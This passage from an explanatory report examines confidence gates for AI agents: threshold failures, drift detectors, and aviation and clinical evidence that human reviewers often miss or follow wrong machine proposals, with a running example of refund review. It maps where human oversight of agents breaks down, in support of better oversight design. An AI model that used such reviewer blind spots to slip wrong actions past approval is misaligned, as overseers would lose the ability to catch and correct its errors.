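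A threshold is even less likely to keep working if the software changes how it calculates confidence. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) describes a controller that chose among 729 ways of setting up an agent for each task, varying the prompt, tools, memory and amount of checking. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to the chosen setup. This averaged 0.0014 over 240 tasks, although the agent succeeded on about 60% of them. A gate with almost any ordinary threshold would have sent every task to a person.

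The number was low because the controller had not yet learned to prefer any setup, and an equal share among 729 options is about 0.0014. The number measured preference for a setup, not the chance of success. Paul suggests rescaling the score or using the gap between the two best options, but did not test either.

Smaller differences in how confidence is defined matter too. Laya provides the highest option probability as one of its confidence scores, while Jev rescales that probability so that an even split between the options counts as zero. A threshold of 0.90 on Jev's scale therefore requires a probability of 0.95 with two options and 0.92 with five. Laya's other score depends on how the probability is spread over all the options, so with three or more options it can rank cases in a different order than the highest probability would.

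### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An operator can add a detector that compares new inputs with past ones and escalates unfamiliar ones. This could catch the first messages in Tamil or the first questions about gift cards, even if the agent is confident about them. But an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong action. She and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the specialist medical questions from the exam questions. It detected the change, but the specialist questions all looked about equally unfamiliar, so it didn't help find the wrong answers. A gate could use such a detector to escalate all the new work, which is safe but saves no labour on that work.

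A detector can also miss a change that does not affect the inputs. In an experiment, Brom and Li swapped the correct labels for some commands partway through a stream, and accuracy among accepted answers fell by 9.5 points. The commands themselves looked the same, so a detector that examined only them would have missed the change. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, customers' messages may not change either. The agent's own confidence is unlikely to reveal such a change. Lin and colleagues argue that a model can't estimate the uncertainty that comes from its tools and surroundings by examining itself.

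The opposite mistake is a false alarm. When Brom and Li switched a stream from Portuguese to English, accuracy among accepted answers barely changed, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably have flagged the switch and sent many correct answers to reviewers.

### Adaptive thresholds

Another approach is to adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive. Brom and Li compared several methods on streams of 9,000 commands in which either new kinds of command appeared or labels were swapped. The methods could learn from every escalated command and from a random 5% of the accepted ones. For the 500-command periods after the change, the table gives the share in which fewer than 95% of accepted answers were right.

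| Method | New kinds of command | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model or threshold | 94% | 96% |
| Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold in steps after errors | 94% | 95% |
| Retraining after every 3,000 commands | 83% | 62% |
| Choosing a new threshold in every period | 37% | 21% |
| Recalibrating, with much more weight on recent outcomes | 26% | 22% |

Adaptive conformal inference did hardly better than leaving the gate unchanged. The two best methods relied on recent outcomes, so they needed many labels. Choosing a new threshold in every period required labels for 302 of every 1,000 commands when new kinds of command appeared, and for 572 when labels were swapped. Even then, many periods missed the target.

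Adaptive thresholds can respond only to errors that someone finds. If the shop adjusted its threshold using the review queue alone, the collection-point errors would never change it, because the queue looks the same every month. If the agent is as confident about those refunds as about its correct ones, a higher threshold can catch them only by escalating the correct ones too. The shop would do better to correct the tracking data or stop the agent from deciding those claims.

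## What does aviation research show about people who monitor reliable machines?

People who supervise a reliable machine often miss its failures while doing other work. They also tend to follow its wrong instructions, even when the correct information is on the same screen. Researchers have found both tendencies in students and professional pilots, mostly in simulators, where the researchers can choose when the machine fails.

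### Monitoring alongside other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people did three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target by hand, managed the fuel and monitored an automatic routine that detected system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high for some people, constantly low for others, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest.

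People caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. People whose only task was monitoring caught nearly every failure in both conditions, so the monitoring was not too hard. The constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor, which suggests that people relax their checks on predictable machines, not only on very good ones.

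Real equipment fails less often than this, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People doing all three tasks were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The timing made no difference for people who only monitored the same system. A third group watched a much simpler display and also did worse late in the session, so monotony may contribute to missed failures, as well as competing work.

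In the running example, these experiments apply best to a supervisor who is supposed to monitor the 9,000 auto-approved actions while doing another job. Only one in 60 of those actions is wrong, and nothing flags the wrong ones. Someone reviewing escalated actions doesn't have to notice that a case needs attention, because the gate has already stopped it. But the reviewer still has to decide whether the agent is right, and different experiments are relevant to that decision.

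### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that measured omission and commission errors in 80 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and displayed the button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others, so its announcements and its instructions were each right 94% of the time. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always correct.

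Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

Even so, the aid improved performance overall. The table's figures for the 12 events are the students' total correct responses minus their correct responses at the other 88 events.

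| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events where it was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 when it failed. If those effects stayed the same, an aid that failed on more than about 20% of events would do more harm than good. In the running example, 35% of the agent's proposals in the review queue are wrong, so reviewers who saw the proposals might make worse decisions than reviewers who judged each case without them. The comparison is rough, because people may check a machine more closely after seeing it fail often, and because every mistake in Skitka's task counted the same.

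On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable, so overrating it doesn't explain why they followed its wrong instructions. They tended to follow more of these instructions if they felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map (a correlation of 0.66), and fewer if they thought it made more errors (−0.44). Skitka asked these questions after the task, and only 39 students answered, so the correlations can't establish what caused the errors. The results suggest that telling reviewers an agent's true error rate might not be enough to make them check its work.

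### Professional pilots

Experience does not prevent automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway.

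Shutting down an engine may be a defensible response to a fire warning, since an airliner can usually fly without one engine and an uncontrolled fire could destroy the aircraft. But checking the other indicators would have taken little effort. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may explain the response better than blind faith in the computer. Pilots who have not been following the engines closely may assume that they missed something, not that the computer is wrong. A reviewer who opens a refund case for the first time, after the agent has read the whole exchange, is in a similar position.

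In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had professional pilots fly scenarios with failures of this kind and then explain their decisions. The pilots were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. An operator who wants to know what reviewers check should therefore record which files they open instead of asking them afterwards.

The same experiment tested whether accountability makes pilots more careful. Making some pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this pattern emerged only in a later analysis, and the more careful pilots may have been more likely to feel accountable. Putting a reviewer's name on each approval may therefore change little by itself.

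The form of the machine's advice also matters. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that tested two aids on pilots flying into ice. One aid identified where the ice was forming, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was right, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel the aircraft moving in a way that contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response, as an agent always does when it asks for approval.

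### A second person, training and reminders

In another experiment in the NASA report, Skitka tested whether a second person would be a safeguard by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The students used the same simulator and a similar aid. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. The rest also had to check every instruction, and were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each group saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

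Across all conditions, students on average missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone, and the "Verify" prompt had no effect. Only teaching people about the errors helped, and it reduced how often they followed wrong instructions but not how often they missed events.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share resisted |
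|---|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 | 36% |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 | 45% |
| Taught about the two kinds of error | 2.59 | 57% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. The improvement in the last row is useful, but those students still followed more than four in ten wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in their journal article on the experiment. Training did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because people have something specific to check when an instruction is wrong but no reason to look when the automation misses an event.

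The second person in each pair shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The result casts doubt on the value of adding a busy colleague, but it doesn't show that an independent reviewer with time to check would fail. NASA also found automation bias in a parallel simulation with crews of two professional pilots, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

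### Do people fail to look, or fail to believe what they see?

A person can follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or can check it and still trust the machine over contrary evidence. Making the evidence easier to see should help in the first case but not in the second.

Skitka tested this by showing people both sources. In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying an airliner after a loud bang. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose 18 times which engine to shut down, as the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport varied. Two more groups faced similar conflicts in scenarios set in a car and a nuclear power plant.

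The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to 1 (always follow the computer). In the airliner scenario, most students chose the more reliable source, whichever it was. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't look at the other evidence, rather than because they see it and dismiss it. But the choices were imaginary and made without time pressure, and the students had exact reliability figures, which a busy reviewer would rarely have.

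In the car and power-plant scenarios, students also tended to side with whichever source called for action. In the power plant, this tendency was strongest when inaction might release radiation. It could matter when an agent asks for permission to act, although a reviewer has to act either way, by approving or refusing.

Manzey and colleagues studied a task closer to an approval queue. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule while doing other tasks. When a fault occurred, one aid diagnosed it, another also listed the repairs, and the most automated one carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis and plan. To check a diagnosis, the student usually had to click on two to four readings, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. In the shop's queue, the tracking record is also one click away from the agent's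 summary.

All three aids improved performance and reduced the students' workload. Automation bias appeared with each, and did not depend on how much of the job the aid did. In earlier experiments with a similar system, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened all the readings they needed, which supports Skitka's explanation. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them.

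A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues complicates that explanation. Some people did skip the checks, but others appeared to see the contradictory reading and discount it, and still others looked at it without taking it in. Putting the tracking record beside the agent's proposal would help only with the skipped checks. Manzey and colleagues also found that seeing the aid fail affected people more than a period of reliable service did, which is a reason to let reviewers see some of the agent's errors early.

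### The attention account and its critics

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connected the two lines of research by proposing that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide their attention. In their account, a person with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling well. If nothing goes visibly wrong, the person has no reason to shift attention back, and may check even less. This explains why people monitored well when they had no other task, and why they kept their attention on a machine whose reliability varied.

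Their review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone doesn't overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. In Skitka's crew experiment, one kind of training did reduce commission errors, so the result fits that conclusion only if "prevent" means "eliminate".

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, dispute that complacency explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they call it a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. For example, an investigator might say that a reviewer approved a bad refund out of complacency, when the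 only evidence of complacency is the bad approval. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker calls Parasuraman and Manzey's model circular in this way. Dekker also objects that investigators and courts can use such terms to blame the person who was on duty.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that concepts of this kind rest on a large body of experiments, can be measured separately from performance, and make predictions that can be proved wrong. But they mainly defended three related concepts: situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They offered less defense of complacency as a concept.

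Measuring people's checking directly is a better answer to the charge of circularity. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, point out that even someone who checks a machine at the ideal rate will miss some failures that occur between checks. So a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, and neither does the 33% detection rate in the 1993 experiment on its own. The life-support experiments are stronger evidence because they recorded which readings people opened before accepting a diagnosis. That record can show that someone checked too little even when the diagnosis was right.

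In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the criticism to the habit of treating people as components of a work system. The running example simplifies in this way by assuming a fixed catch rate. In the experiments, people's catch rate changed with their other duties, their training and the machine's recent performance. An operator can measure that rate without deciding whether complacency exists.

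### Loss of skill

Monitoring can also erode the skills that people need when they take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operators no longer practise the ordinary work, yet they have to step in when something unusual goes wrong. They also have to monitor for long periods, which is tiring. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before.

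Later evidence suggests that some skills last better than others. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports on an experiment in which the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Hand-eye skills tended to last, while cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, were most at risk. Reviewing refunds is also cognitive work, although the sample was small and the comparison between the two jobs is loose.

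Reviewers in the running example still decide 1,000 cases a month, so they get far more practice than a pilot who rarely has to take over. But the gate sends them cases where the agent's confidence is low. Staff may become less skilled at judging ordinary refunds, a skill they would need to audit the auto-approved actions or to process all 10,000 cases by hand if the shop had to switch off the agent.

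### How similar is an approval queue?

The simulators differ from the shop's review queue in several ways that could affect the catch rate.

| | Simulator experiments | The shop's review queue |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a check | Often nothing, sometimes an instruction | Every case waits for a decision |
| How often the machine fails | At 12% of events in Skitka's first experiment | 35% of proposals are wrong |
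| Evidence against the machine | Always correct in Skitka's experiments | May be missing or out of date |
| Time to respond | Ten seconds for a gauge in the red zone | Minutes or hours |
| Other work | Continuous | Depends on staffing |

More time and a clear request for a decision should make reviewers better at catching errors than the students were. Frequent errors should also help, if people respond to an agent's failures as they did to those of the life-support aid. A gate may have this advantage over a system in which people review every action. When reviewers see all 10,000 actions, only 5% are wrong, so the agent seems much more like the reliable machines that people stopped checking.

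Skitka's students could settle any doubt by glancing at a gauge they knew was correct, yet most of them followed most of the wrong instructions. A reviewer of an AI agent's actions has a harder task when the evidence is incomplete. For example, a tracking record may not show whether a parcel arrived.

With a gate, reviewers also know that the agent was unsure about every case it escalated. The simulated aids in the aviation experiments presented right and wrong instructions in the same way, so those experiments can't show whether knowing that an aid is unsure makes people check more carefully.

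## How do clinicians handle wrong advice, and has routing by confidence worked in clinics?

Clinicians often follow wrong advice from AI, and experience makes this less common but doesn't prevent it. But in breast screening, using an AI score to decide how many radiologists read each image has worked well. In a large Swedish trial, this approach cut the number of readings by 44% and found more cancers. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial doesn't show that a machine can safely act alone on the cases where its confidence is highest.

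### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The bias that aviation researchers found in pilots also affects doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps decide the patient's next step. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

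| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Even they gave the right category less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Their advantage over the others is large, but the group had only five people. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

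These figures don't measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. The AI system was simulated, no patient depended on the ratings, and the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems now in clinical use, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every image, so the drop from about 80% to 20% compares good advice with bad. The harm compared with no advice may be smaller.

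The high error rate is less of a drawback for an approval queue, because the 30% rate in the main part of the experiment is close to the 35% in the running example's queue. On average, the 27 radiologists gave a correct rating after about 27% of wrong suggestions. If the shop's reviewers had that catch rate, they would stop about 95 of the 350 wrong actions in the queue, and 405 wrong actions a month would take effect instead of 220. Reviewers would probably do somewhat better than 27%, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category, while a reviewer only has to refuse the action.

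*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller experiment, did compare readers with and without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once each way. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone but 23% when they saw the AI's mark. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

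### Advice from people, chatbots and unreliable assistants

Doctors don't seem more likely to follow advice when they think it comes from a machine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

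Both groups did much worse after wrong advice, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as much. A reviewer's stated scepticism about an agent is therefore poor evidence that they will catch its errors.

Each doctor saw two cases with wrong advice, and individuals differed widely on them. Among radiologists, 28% got both right and another 28% got both wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. Some of the most easily misled doctors had fairly high accuracy overall. With only two such cases per person, chance accounts for part of this spread, but the results suggest that a team's average catch rate can hide reviewers who catch almost no errors.

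Doctors who know about the weaknesses of language models can still be misled by their fluent advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions.

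Doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average includes the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it averaged about 28 points on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, although doing so was optional. Training did not prevent the bias, but because everyone in the trial had taken the course, the trial could not show whether training reduced it.

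The experiment most like an approval queue is a pilot by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They asked 59 nurses and nine doctors to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points.

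They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, even though the feedback showed them that the AI was wrong about half the time. On average, they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, but they often accepted them anyway. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate for wrong recommendations may be slightly higher. The participants came from an online panel, and nobody independently checked their qualifications.

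With these two rates, the shop's reviewers would stop 175 of the 350 wrong actions in the queue and block about 107 of the 650 right ones, which is a small net gain if a wrongful block counts the same as an error. If they reviewed all 10,000 actions, they would stop 250 errors and block more than 1,500 right actions. At these rates, review does more good than harm only when more than about a quarter of the actions reviewed are wrong. Since only 5% of all actions are wrong, review can meet this condition only if a gate concentrates errors in the queue.

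### How large is the effect?

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) covers 13 studies that separated the effects of right and wrong advice. These often found that wrong advice made clinicians less accurate, though clinicians agreed with it less often than with right advice. The studies measured such different things that averaging their results would reveal little about any particular task. Experiments in which the same kind of people also worked without AI provide a more useful comparison.

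*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) measured participants' accuracy on X-ray images before and after they saw an AI's decision and a map of the image areas it was based on. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) used a similar design with 223 dermatologists. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 623 members of the public could tell melanoma from a harmless mole.

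| Who received the wrong advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| All participants in the X-ray experiment | −4.8 points |
| Students in the X-ray experiment | −9.6 points |
| Dermatologists (Küper) | −7 points |
| Public, shown only the AI's answer and its confidence (Xu and colleagues) | −14.6 points |
| Public, also shown a language model's explanation (Xu and colleagues) | −21.1 points |

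The losses are much smaller than the 60-point gap in the mammography experiment, partly because they are measured against unaided work. With explanations, the public's accuracy rose by 13.4 points instead of 8.6 when the AI was right, but fell further when it was wrong. An agent that argues for its proposed refund may affect an inexperienced reviewer in the same way.

Explanations did not remove the harm for clinicians either. In a multicentre experiment led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, a result cited in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*. When the biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

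### Does experience protect?

The mammography and aneurysm experiments both suggest that experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that also suggests this. In it, 21 clinicians assessed children's records for autism, with an AI suggestion for two of their four cases. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had completed their training were right 67% of the time and trainees were never right, though these percentages come from only a handful of decisions. Both groups were confident whether or not the AI was right, so a reviewer's confidence in an approval may not help an operator find bad approvals.

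The strongest claim that experience protects against wrong advice comes from Xu and colleagues, who also tested 153 primary care doctors. The doctors named the most likely skin disease from a photograph, and wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise made them resilient.

Another explanation is that the doctors had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The researchers also found that a larger share of medical students than doctors were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on cases where the AI was right. But a doctor with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still misdiagnose both of two cases where the AI was wrong about 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. The comparison with students fits the idea that knowledge protects people from wrong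 advice, but the measure can't separate deference from not knowing the answer.

Experienced doctors may also lose skill once AI takes over part of their work. Sánchez describes an observational study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months after. The procedures were not assigned at random, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the drop.

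### Good advice that clinicians ignore

The dermatologists in Küper's study had the opposite problem from the radiologists. They rated 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

When a dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer 86% of the time. But when the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the AI's answer only 10% of the time. Across all 5,352 decisions, the participants abandoned a right answer after wrong AI advice 82 times and failed to accept a correct AI answer when their own was wrong 1,245 times. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, although the AI alone was right on 79% of the cases.

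Several things could explain the difference from the mammography experiment. The dermatologists had answered before they saw the advice, had an average of 15 years' experience, and knew the AI's error rate. Answering first doesn't fully protect against wrong advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (2020), 12 dermatologists also classified images alone before seeing the AI's answers. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time. The AI still raised their overall accuracy from 65.0% to 73.6%.

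Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors also gained little from a good adviser. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can quickly check a marked spot on an image, but checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial didn't test this explanation. If it is right, reviewers should do better when they can quickly inspect the evidence for an action, such as a tracking record, than when they have to redo the agent's work.

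### How screening programmes route mammograms

Breast screening is the closest medical parallel to the confidence gate. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a discussion or a third reader settles disagreements. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, so most second readings only confirm that an image is normal. An AI score can help direct second readings to the images that need them.

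The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. A commercial program gave each examination in the AI group a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. The AI group required 44% fewer readings. This is close to the 45% reduction expected if a tenth of examinations score 10, since 100 examinations would then require 110 readings instead of 200.

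Sánchez reports the results of the trial's three analyses. The last covers interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

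Interval cancers are screening's closest equivalent to silent errors, so their rate is the most relevant result for comparison with a confidence gate. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that halving the reading for most exams reduced missed cancers than that it did not make screening noticeably worse.

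Screening found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It also can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks on the images, and the marks may account for much of the improvement in detection.

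The German PRAIM study (Eisemann et al., 2025) used a rule closer to a confidence gate. It covered 463,094 women, including 260,739 whose radiologists used AI. The program labelled an examination as normal when its confidence in that result was high, and gave no label when its confidence was low. If a radiologist judged an examination to be normal but the program had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

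Radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3). The safety net contributed to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had labelled normal. Automatically approving examinations with that label would have missed those cancers.

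PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but a radiologist's reasons for using it may still have affected the results. Two radiologists still read each examination, so any time saved came from reading the images labelled normal faster. The published results didn't include interval cancers.

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023, would let the AI decide some cases alone. It learns the range of AI scores in which clinicians have done better than the AI, using past cases where the score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis are all known. It then sends new cases in that range to a clinician. This is a form of learning to defer, and it needs only the AI's score, not the image or access to the AI's internal workings.

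On records from British breast screening, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers than double reading, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of the five AI systems tested. These results were all calculated from past decisions, so they assume that clinicians would judge the cases as they had before, even though they would now see a harder selection and know that the system had left those cases for a clinician.

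### Why routing worked, and what an agent's self-report lacks

A screening program answers one question about one type of image, and the answer doesn't depend on a customer's story or on earlier steps. Developers can train and test it on many examples of exactly the decision it will make. An agent that issues refunds, edits accounts and writes messages makes a much wider range of decisions.

A screening program's score also differs from a language model's stated confidence in how it is produced. The program is a classifier trained on images with known diagnoses to make its score more accurate, while a language model's stated confidence seldom gets such training. Both can appear as 0.93, but only the classifier's score has been tested for how well it separates cancer from healthy tissue.

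Even a trained classifier needs testing in the setting where it will be used. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUROC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not tell how poorly it performed overall. Many AUROCs for coding agents' stated confidence are in the same range.

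MASAI's score also differed from an agent's confidence score, because it measured how likely a woman was to have cancer, not how sure the program was of its answer. An examination with the highest score got a second reader even if the program was nearly certain that it showed cancer. This rule directed human effort to the cases where a miss would do the most harm, which a single confidence threshold for all of an agent's actions does not do.

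Screening programmes also learn whether their readers were right. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area was cancer, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers the readers missed. This takes time, and the MASAI trial had to follow women after screening to count the interval cancers. But the follow-up includes women whose images everyone considered normal, whereas a shop has no such record for its 9,000 auto-approved actions.

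Finally, the trials kept one radiologist reading low-score mammograms as a second safeguard, though a low score may make that radiologist less careful. In an experiment with ten British screening readers, which Sánchez also describes, readers found 71% of a set of cancers when they worked alone but only 39% when an AI had failed to mark them. Readers influenced by the AI therefore still caught some of the cancers it missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked less at the images in which the AI had missed a cancer. The test set contained many more AI errors than a clinic would see. In MASAI, any loss of care was too small to produce a clear rise in interval cancers.

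Under MASAI's rule, one person at the shop would check each of the 9,000 high-confidence actions, and two people would check each of the other 1,000. That comes to 11,000 reviews a month, far fewer than the 20,000 needed if two people checked every action, but 11 times as many as the gate in the running example requires.

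## How well do people review the actions of AI agents, and does asking less often help?

People who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time can miss most of the dangerous ones. In a test with 1,053 people, they stopped 13.6% of them. Asking less often should help if the gate sends reviewers mostly real errors, because people catch a larger share of problems when problems are common. But if the agent's confidence ranks its actions poorly, reviewers will still see mostly correct actions, and most of the errors will go through without review.

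### One dangerous command among routine ones

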